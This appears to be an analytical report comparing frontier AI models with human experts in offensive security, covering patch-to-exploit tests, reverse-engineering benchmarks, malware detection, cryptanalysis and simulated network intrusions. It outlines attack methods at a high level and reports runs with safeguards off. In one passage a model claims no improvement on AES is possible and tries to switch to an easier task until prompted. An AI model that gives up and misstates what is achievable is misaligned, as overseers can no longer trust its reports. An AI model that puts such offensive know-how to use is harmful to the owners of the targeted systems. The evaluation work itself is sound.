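A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, which doesn't need the programmer's comments or variable names. Suppose a programmer writes a line that locks an account after more than five failed logins. In the compiled program, the processor reads a number stored 24 bytes past the start of a block of memory, compares it with five, and jumps to another address if the number is larger. Those instructions don't show that the number counts failed logins or that the block describes an account. Developers often also "strip" the program, which deletes its list of function names.

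A disassembler turns the raw bytes back into readable processor instructions. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs loops, conditions and function calls in something like the C language. For the account example, it might produce a line that checks whether the value at "a1 + 24" exceeds 5 and then calls "sub_4012a0". The decompiler made up the names "a1" and "sub_4012a0", so an analyst has to work out what they stand for from how the rest of the program uses them.

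*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of how professional reverse engineers work. The analyst first identifies the file type, looks through the file's text strings and functions, and traces which parts of the code control the behaviour of interest. The analyst then identifies the algorithm and works out exactly what input it accepts. A wrong guess at any point can send the analyst back to the start.

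Some developers deliberately make their programs harder to reverse engineer. They pack a program, so that its code stays encrypted until it runs, or obfuscate it by replacing simple code with convoluted code that does the same thing. Anti-debugging checks make the program behave differently when someone runs it in a debugger. Few people can get past these defenses, while Spence and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers produce about 732,000 new malicious files a day.

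### From a patch to an exploit

Attackers also reverse engineer security updates. They compare the old program with the patched one, find the functions that changed, and work out which flaw the change removed. They can then attack machines that haven't installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models could do this with safeguards off.

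The first test used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the models did have source code. They received the changed lines, the severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' test for the flaw, which would have given away much of the answer. Each model had three attempts per patch and no internet access.

Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. It then turned eight of them into exploits that ran its own code, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws but exploited only two.

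Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In a separate run of 50 attempts per flaw, it triggered seven flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 did so with only one.

The second test covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all made public after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the old and new compiled programs, a decompiled copy, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public advisories. The models could try their code on a live Windows machine as an ordinary user.

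Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then used eight of those flaws to gain full control of the machine, at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. No other model gained full control, though Opus 4.8 came close several times. It could read and write the kernel's memory and had found where the kernel was, but it couldn't combine these abilities into a complete attack.

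Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and gained full control through one rated unlikely.

The Windows test was easier than attacking many closed products, because Microsoft publishes the names of the kernel's functions and the models were allowed to use them. The times also understate how long an attacker would need. They come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and each flaw was timed separately from zero, so an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once to match them. The Windows times also exclude about two hours of decompiling beforehand.

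For a human baseline, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They also mention the WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and the Citrix Bleed flaw, which had a public exploit after about two weeks. These are calendar times, and nobody knows how many hours of work they included or when the attackers started. WannaCry is an especially poor comparison because it used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

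Comparing 12 hours with a month therefore exaggerates the model's advantage, and the price is a better measure. $2,000 would buy 20 hours of expert work, and few people could build a Windows kernel exploit in that time, even with the patch to guide them.

Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview failed to produce a full exploit for more than half the patches in each test. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find unpatched machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and the Firefox ones ran in a standalone engine without the browser's sandbox.

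Even so, speed matters a great deal here. The Firefox patches in the study took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Mozilla's public code. Mythos Preview had its first exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected browser. This strongly supports the speed-up view, because the model could already tell from the patch where to look.

### Programs that no model has seen

Small reverse-engineering puzzles no longer test the best models very well. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave models five minutes to find the password, key or file that a small stripped program would accept. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly generated puzzles, most of which came from fewer than 50 lines of code. It solved only 3 of 8 puzzles that hobbyists had published, which were more complicated.

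Spence and colleagues show how much a program's size and familiarity affect AI models' ability to reverse-engineer it. They tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three file compressors, each compiled in eight ways. Both models fully solved every version of a new 1,100-line program and of a well-known public compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines, averaging no more than $3 per version in each case. On the third, a new, full-sized program, GPT-5.5 solved only three of the eight versions and Sol seven, at more than eight times the cost.

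The researchers therefore wrote 19 programs from scratch for their benchmark, SRE-Bench, which took more than 5,000 hours of expert work. The programs average about 16,900 lines and include network software, games, file compressors, firmware and imitation malware. The researchers used different compiler settings and 44 home-made protections to turn them into 262 compiled programs, with six tasks for each. In one set of tasks, the model has to work out an undocumented, encrypted network protocol well enough to write a program that uses it.

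The table shows the five best models with their public safeguards on and a limit of six hours per program.

| Model | Programs graded, out of 262 | Share of graded programs fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
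| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | $23.60 | 81 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | $17.80 | 46 minutes |

Astra has the fewest graded programs because it often refused on safety grounds. If every ungraded program counted as a failure, its share would drop to 57%, still far ahead of the others.

With safeguards off and no spending limit, Astra fully solved 88.0% of the programs on an average attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% and 98.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 88.0% beside 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 scored the same 12.5% with safeguards on and a time limit. Sol's 55.9%, also listed there, is a fairer comparison.

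Astra's results on protected programs are the most impressive. With the compiler settings held constant, protection cut Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although it cost 1.5 times as much per task solved. As far as the researchers know, more than half of the protections have no public implementation, so Astra probably couldn't have got past them by remembering published solutions.

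According to Irregular, Astra found the text-message flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse-engineering parts of the phone's system software.

SRE-Bench is probably the best 2026 test of this skill, but it is not fully independent because some of its authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can ask the researchers to test a model but can't inspect the programs, which have to stay secret to remain useful. The researchers also didn't time human experts on the tasks. Astra can clearly do work that usually requires a specialist, but SRE-Bench can't show whether it does that work better than the best specialists.

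### What still causes failures

Benkraouda and colleagues studied where agents get stuck by running nine models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from CTFs. In failed runs on the harder puzzles, agents usually got through the early steps but didn't understand the program's central algorithm. Agents recognised it in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. They tended to reread the same code in failed runs, while in successful ones they moved on to writing a script to produce the answer.

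Giving the agents larger budgets, more rounds of planning or instructions not to give up turned only 10 to 15% of the failures into successes. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents failed for lack of competence rather than resources. But they raised the budget only from $3 to $5 per puzzle. More thinking can help a newer model substantially. In SRE-Bench, Sol's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.8% at medium reasoning effort to 55.8% at the maximum.

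Most of the models in SRE-Bench's public test still fail on heavily protected programs, though Astra no longer does. Very large programs are mostly untested. The longest program in SRE-Bench has about 29,000 lines, while large commercial products can have millions. The benchmark also provides little evidence of how well models handle code for unusual processors, since only six of its 262 compiled programs are firmware.

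Even with Astra, it is hard to know which answers are right. With safeguards off, 126 of its 1,048 attempts (12%) fell short of full marks, and on 69 programs it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The benchmark's private grader can tell the successes from the failures, but an analyst has no such grader. An analyst can check a reconstructed network protocol by connecting to the real server, but a claim about what a piece of malware will do next month is much harder to check.

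### Project Ire and the files it missed

Malware analysts use reverse engineering to decide whether a file is harmful. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent built to do this (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that the agent receives a file with no information about its origin. It maps the program's structure, examines and summarises the important functions, and records the evidence for each claim. A separate tool checks the final report against that evidence.

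Microsoft measured the agent's precision, the share of flagged files that were malware, and its recall, the share of malware that it flagged. On a public collection of Windows drivers, precision was 98% and recall was 83%. Microsoft then tested the agent on nearly 4,000 harder files that the company's other automated systems couldn't classify and that were waiting for human experts. Precision fell only to 89%, but recall fell to 26%. The agent flagged 4% of the harmless files in this harder set.

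Together, these rates imply roughly the following numbers for 4,000 files:

| | Malware | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 580 | 70 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 1,640 | 1,710 | 3,350 |
| Total | 2,220 | 1,780 | 4,000 |

An analyst who starts with the 650 files the agent flagged will find malware in about eight of every nine, with a written explanation of where to look. This saves a lot of time. But almost half of the 3,350 files the agent didn't flag are also malware, so a missing flag is little evidence that a file is safe. The analyst still has to examine all of them, which is 84% of the original work.

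Project Ire could sometimes match or beat an expert on a single file. Microsoft says it was the first reverse engineer at the company, "human or machine", to make a strong enough case to justify automatically blocking a particular sample from an advanced hacking group. In Help Net Security's article *Project Ire*, a Microsoft research manager said the agent had several times disagreed with a human expert and turned out to be right. These are selected successes, so the 26% recall is better evidence of its overall performance.

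Those results come from 2025 models. Microsoft's page on *Project Ire* still gives only the results on drivers. The clearest sign of progress since then comes from the imitation malware in SRE-Bench, where a model has to undo everything the program did to a computer without damaging the user's files. Astra averaged 5.72 of the six tasks on the programs it didn't refuse, compared with 2.06 for Sol and 0.19 for Claude Fable 5.1.

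Cleaning up an infected computer is a realistic job for an analyst, and Astra did it almost perfectly. But the researchers wrote all four malware programs themselves, and the model doesn't have to distinguish malware from harmless files. Astra's score therefore doesn't show how many malicious files it would have caught among the roughly 1,640 that Project Ire missed.

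## Uneven skill across web, memory, cryptographic and hardware attacks

Human hackers specialise because attacks on websites, memory, cryptography and hardware require very different knowledge. AI models' skill also varies across these areas, and their weak areas have changed since 2025.

### What each type of attack demands

To attack a website, a hacker has to learn what the site should and shouldn't allow. XBOW had trouble with this in 2025, when someone had to tell it that the prescriptions on a medical website were private. An outsider usually has to work out these rules without the source code, which stays on the website's server.

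A memory attack depends on controlling exactly where a program keeps its data, which is difficult but requires little knowledge of what the program is for. An attack on the mathematics of cryptography requires a faster way to solve a problem than the scheme's designers thought possible. The attacker may need to know decades of published research, but can do most of the work without interacting with a target.

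Hardware attacks often require physical access and careful measurement. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a secret key from measurements of, for example, a chip's power use while it works. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a brief change in voltage, to cause an error they can exploit. Firmware, the software built into a device, is easier to study. Someone may have to copy it off a chip first, but can then analyse it like any other compiled program.

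The attacks also differ in how quickly and clearly the attacker learns whether an idea worked. This matters a lot for a model because it can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts will produce three successes on average. A perfect test would reject the other 297, but a test that wrongly passes 5% of failures would let through about 15 of them, and someone would have to check these along with the three real successes.

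Memory attacks give excellent feedback, but in web attacks a program can't easily detect when a site has failed to enforce one of its own rules. A recovered cryptographic key is easy to test, but many attacks on ciphers would take far too long to run, so experts have to check the reasoning on paper. In hardware attacks, measurements from the chip are noisy, and a careless attempt can destroy it.

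### CAI against people on 54 puzzles

Good feedback did not make AI better than people at memory attacks in 2025. In that year's comparison on 54 CTF puzzles, CAI was 11 times faster than human experts overall, but the results that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give for each category vary enormously:

| Category | CAI's total time | Human total time | Human time divided by CAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
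| Forensics | 7 minutes | 4.7 days | 938 |
| Reverse engineering | 9 minutes | 4.8 days | 774 |
| Robotics | 7 minutes | 3.5 days | 741 |
| Web | 9 minutes | 8.7 hours | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | 28 minutes | 10.7 hours | 23 |
| Exploiting compiled programs | 27.6 hours | 21.5 hours | 0.77 |
| Cryptography | 2.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.47 |

People were about 1.3 times faster than CAI at exploiting compiled programs, the category that includes most memory attacks, and 2.1 times faster at cryptography. CAI was still much cheaper in both. Its cryptography runs cost $2.03, compared with $60 for people at about $49 an hour.

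The ratios in the hundreds are hard to believe as measures of skill. The human time for robotics is exactly 84 hours, or three and a half days, which looks more like elapsed time than time spent working. Forensics, reverse engineering and robotics make up 88% of the total human time. On the other four categories combined, CAI was only about 1.4 times faster than people.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the two categories were slow because they demand creative exploitation and mathematical insight, which language models handled less well. Newer models have since had some of their most impressive results in these fields. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, and Anthropic had reported new mathematical attacks two months earlier. Feedback alone can't explain the improvement, because exploits were just as easy to test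 in 2025 and a reliable test helps only when the model is good enough to succeed occasionally.

### Websites without the source code

CAI's 56-fold lead on web puzzles looks much less impressive beside a newer, harder test. *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private "labs", which are simulated websites and programming interfaces that BB Arena built from its own security research. The models get no source code or hints. In the table of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved the most labs, 22, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each.

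The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. Each lab has four stages, from the first break to the completed attack, and a model must prove all four to solve the lab. A stage counts only if the lab's software detected the action and the agent's log contains the exact proof. Claude Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 stages (45%). Its 22 solved labs account for 88 of them. The other 90 came from labs it failed, with at most three from each, so it must have made some progress in at least 30 of those labs.

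A time limit also seems to have cut many attempts short. Fourteen of the 20 ranked entries averaged between 23 and 26 minutes per lab. GPT-6 Sol averaged only six minutes and solved five labs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ten and solved 12.

The ranking leaves out several of the strongest models. It doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, any Claude Fable or Mythos model, or any Google model. BB Arena tested 31 combinations of model and effort setting, but left 11 unranked because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs. Some of the missing models may be among those 11. Refusals hardly affected the scores of the ranked models, which had only one refusal between them. Opus 5's 22% is therefore a fair score for this test, but a poor guide to what the best model could do with safeguards off.

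The ranking includes no people, so it doesn't show how many labs a leading web hacker would solve in 25 minutes each. Skilled people had presumably found similar flaws before, since the operators' own research inspired the labs. The operators also sell labs for training AI, and low scores help advertise those labs.

The test does show how cheap this level of skill has become. Running the whole benchmark cost $33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, and $923 with Opus 5. BB Arena also shows a weakness that bug-bounty rankings can hide, because it counts every lab a model fails, while XBOW could skip websites that looked unpromising.

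### Faulty code and broken mathematics

An attack on cryptography can target the mathematical algorithm or the code that implements it. If the code doesn't check a signature, an attacker can forge messages however strong the algorithm is. The flaws AI found in the OpenSSL library were coding errors, and finding them takes much the same skill as finding flaws in other software. A weakness in an algorithm is rarer and more serious, because it affects every program that uses the algorithm.

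Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes coding errors that Claude Mythos Preview had already found in several major cryptographic libraries. It also describes new mathematical attacks that the model found, which Anthropic reported in July 2026.

The most important result was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was in the third round of a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos Preview did.

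This halved HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's efficiency advantage. The designers withdrew the scheme from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

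The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, enough to pay an expert for 1,000 hours at $100 an hour. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. The best attack of its kind on a seven-round version had to try 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a calculation that gives the same result for all 256, so the attacker doesn't have to try them. Together with other changes, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

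The seven-round attack is still impossible in practice. The attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and would then have to perform about 2⁸⁹ operations. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct because nobody can run the whole attack. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs against a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours and recovers the key.

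At first, Mythos Preview claimed that nobody could improve on existing attacks on AES. It later tried to switch to an easier cipher. A researcher told it to keep going and look for something worth publishing, but supplied no cryptographic ideas. This prompting was necessary, but it was a much smaller contribution than expert guidance.

A third result was a larger advance on earlier work, on a cipher called LEA. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was still studying the attack's limits when it announced the result. Improvements on three other algorithms, including the hash function SHA-1, were less than tenfold.

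Anthropic concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". An independent cryptographer was more cautious in the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), calling the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES one a small step. Neither result introduced fundamentally new mathematics. The HAWK attack combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The cryptographer thinks too few people have studied such problems to be sure that no good attacks remain.

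That describes what the model did well, but it doesn't much weaken the comparison with people, because much expert research consists of applying known tools well. Specialists also had a strong reason to attack HAWK before NIST adopted it. A leading cryptographer might publish a result like this one. It doesn't show that the model can produce such results reliably, because Anthropic hasn't given a success rate across all the algorithms it tried.

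On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four more papers based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One presents a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The algorithm beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At the key sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks, and Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

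MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that 21 independent cryptographers agreed the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. They called the computation it requires "galactic" but expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The paper is evidence of mathematical skill, but hackers could not use the attack to break into real systems.

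### What the NSA disclosed

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said frontier AI companies had reported these discoveries to the government. A US official said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

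The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the NSA told organisations that run or supply national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency told them to list the public-key algorithms they use, update their systems and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

The NSA did not identify the companies or the affected algorithms, give a method or cost for an attack, or claim that anyone had broken encryption in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that this statement doesn't name the affected systems either.

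The two statements can both be true. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that they answer different questions. An attack that is impractical today still threatens data that must stay secret for decades, because an adversary can store the data until someone develops a better attack.

Outside experts suspect that the discovery concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of internet traffic. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points to the NSA's advice that systems that can't yet use quantum-resistant methods should use the strongest approved options from a 2015 list. The NSA had dropped a common 256-bit curve from that list. Wang suspects that the agency already knew of a weakness in such curves and is warning people now because AI has found it too.

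If Wang is right, AI has independently reproduced a secret discovery by some of the world's best cryptographers, which would be strong evidence for the parity view. But this is speculation, and the NSA hasn't confirmed any of it. The warning shows the agency took the companies' findings seriously. Without knowing the method, outsiders can't judge how difficult the discovery was or how much of the work AI did.

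### Attacks on hardware

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests include current hardware as well as software, but they provide little evidence about physical attacks. Irregular groups its scores by predicted difficulty rather than by type of target, so GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate doesn't show how well it attacks hardware.

The text-message flaw that Astra found was in the phone's software, so the attack didn't require measuring or interfering with the chip. Astra tested its idea on its own message databases before changing the target message, and it could easily check whether the message had changed.

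CAI's 54 puzzles don't fill this gap because they had no separate hardware category. They included robotics, but the human time for it is doubtful. Bajaj and colleagues at least describe using agents to look for flaws in firmware.

A model might do well at parts of a hardware attack. Once someone has recorded a chip's power use, finding the secret key is largely statistics and programming. It takes different skills to attach the probes and to notice that a strange signal comes from a loose wire. A fair test would give specialists and a model the same recorded measurements, then ask both to collect their own, with a technician following the model's instructions.

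The table's last column rates how well the evidence supports a comparison with elite hackers.

| Type of attack | Best recent result | Human comparison | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Claude Opus 5 solved 22 of 100 labs in BB Arena | None on the same labs | Low: several top models are missing |
| Memory | GPT-6 Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox | A specialist rated the older Mythos Preview on a par with a competent browser researcher | Moderate: the browser result comes from OpenAI |
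| Cryptographic code | An AI system found all 12 OpenSSL flaws announced in January 2026 | Outside maintainers confirmed the flaws, but nobody measured how hard people had searched | Moderate |
| Cryptographic mathematics | Mythos Preview halved HAWK's effective key length | Experts had missed the attack in two years of review | Moderate: the attack is easy to check, but the success rate is unknown |
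| Hardware | GPT-6 Astra found a software flaw in an up-to-date phone | None | Very low: the result involved no physical attack |

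## Breaking into whole networks

One study compared AI agents built on 2025 models with human professionals at breaking into a live network. AISI has since given much better models harder tests, but those tests used simulated networks and, as far as anyone has reported, no human competitors.

### Ten professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-type systems, in 12 sections, seven open to the public and five behind a VPN. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and required extra protection on its more sensitive machines. Each professional received a student account and agreed to spend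 at least ten hours testing. The professionals and agents all used virtual computers running Kali Linux.

The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, for the study. It is a scaffold in which a supervising model divides up the work and writes instructions for sub-agents, while a separate component checks that each reported flaw is relevant and reproducible. When a session gets long, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the model's memory and continues. This let it work for 16 hours, though the researchers counted only the first ten. They ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mixture of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

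Each flaw earned points for how hard it was to find, how hard it was to exploit and how much harm it could do, with harm scored from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Testers who exploited a flaw gained all its exploitation points, while those who only confirmed it had a fifth of those points subtracted from their score. For example, a critical flaw with 3 points for finding and 5 for exploitation would earn 16 points if exploited, but 10 (3 − 1 + 8) if only confirmed. This formula gives difficult work more credit than ordinary penetration tests do, since they tend to favour easy flaws.

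| Competitor | Valid flaws | Valid share of reports | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
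| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

With the mixed models, ARTEMIS came second and beat nine of the ten professionals. It led the next professional by only 5.2 points, so a single extra critical flaw could have reversed their order. Still, its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it also came second on severity alone and third on both complexity and the number of valid flaws. The winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the study's computer, which may have widened the gap between them. ARTEMIS did worse with GPT-5, beating only five of the professionals.

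It is much less clear that any of the professionals were elite. Lin and colleagues recruited them through referrals, professional organisations and security communities, and selected them based on their self-reported education, certificates and published vulnerabilities. A leading exploit developer might have taken part, but the selection didn't require that level of skill. The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, so beating nine of them partly meant beating some fairly weak performances.

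Breaking into the network didn't require elite skill either. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. Together they found 49 different flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. With so many flaws, a tester could score well by searching widely, and ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents searching at once, about three on average. The university's IT staff watched the logs for problems during the agents' runs but didn't try to keep the agents out.

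ARTEMIS submitted more false reports than the human professionals did. Two of the 11 reports from its better version were invalid, as were five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. False reports waste the time of penetration testing clients, but they would matter less to a criminal, who can try the next idea. ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces.

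Some variants of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester. These may not include the variant that came second. The $18 presumably leaves out the pay of the team member who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them if they did something dangerous. The saving also depends on the human rate, and the researchers paid each participant $2,000 for at least ten hours, or up to $200 an hour.

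The scaffold made a large difference on the university network, where GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. On the Cybench CTF puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. On the network, CyAgent ended its own run after just under two hours, and Codex did so after less than 20 minutes. Two other agents, including Claude Code, refused the task, and a third got stuck at the reconnaissance stage. CTF scores were therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could keep a long search organised.

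ARTEMIS's result is good evidence that in 2025 AI could match strong professionals at finding many flaws in a large, untidy network. All the models involved are now long out of date, so the result probably understates what AI can do on such a network today. It provides little evidence about hardened targets.

### The Last Ones and the length of tasks

AISI builds its own ranges, so it can run the same attack many times and count the failures. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI.

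Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts.

In an attack this long, a slightly better success rate at each step can make a model much more likely to finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six in ten. So the newer version of Mythos Preview may have been only slightly better at each step. Each version had ten attempts, so the difference between them could also be partly luck.

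AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it, not the time the model takes. A model's score is the length of the longest task it can complete with a given reliability.

Predictions depend heavily on how fast this length grows. It would almost triple in a year if it doubled every eight months, but grow eightfold if it doubled every four. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026, and models still improved faster than it expected.

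Task length helps track models over time, but it doesn't rank them against elite hackers. The human times are often estimates, and a task may be long because it has many routine steps. A patient professional might finish The Last Ones in 20 hours without doing anything that a browser exploit developer would find difficult. Once a model can complete the longest tasks available, task length shows only that the model's limit is somewhere above them.

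### Single skills and complete attacks

In CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. It completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. In Irregular's separate tests of single skills, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time.

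Astra could therefore do the individual network tasks perfectly and still fail about two in five complete attacks. Small risks of failure add up over a long attack. The agent also has to remember what it has found, choose between possible routes and notice when one leads nowhere. Short tests hardly measure these skills.

Astra's advantage over Sol was small in these short tests because both models scored near the maximum. The gap was much larger on AISI's hardest range.

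### How Zero Energy worked

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model could find its own attack path in a network whose builders had already considered likely threats.

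The network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and deciding who can log in to what. The network has three Active Directory "forests", for corporate work, management, and research and development. Each forest has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary computers. The machines sign or encrypt internal traffic to stop an intruder from altering or reading it, and each runs software that looks for suspicious activity.

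The models began on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but they had no login for the network. Their goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. Windows systems often accept this kind as proof of identity, so an intruder who has it can act as the administrator without knowing the password. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints, and it turned off internet access, so they couldn't search for published techniques.

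| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model. The headline's "five hours" refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

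At $100 an hour, the median cost of $168 would pay for less than two hours of an expert's time, and even the older Astra's $429 would pay for just over four. An expert would probably need that long just to understand the network. These costs are OpenAI's public prices for the computing, so they leave out the pay of the people who prepared the test.

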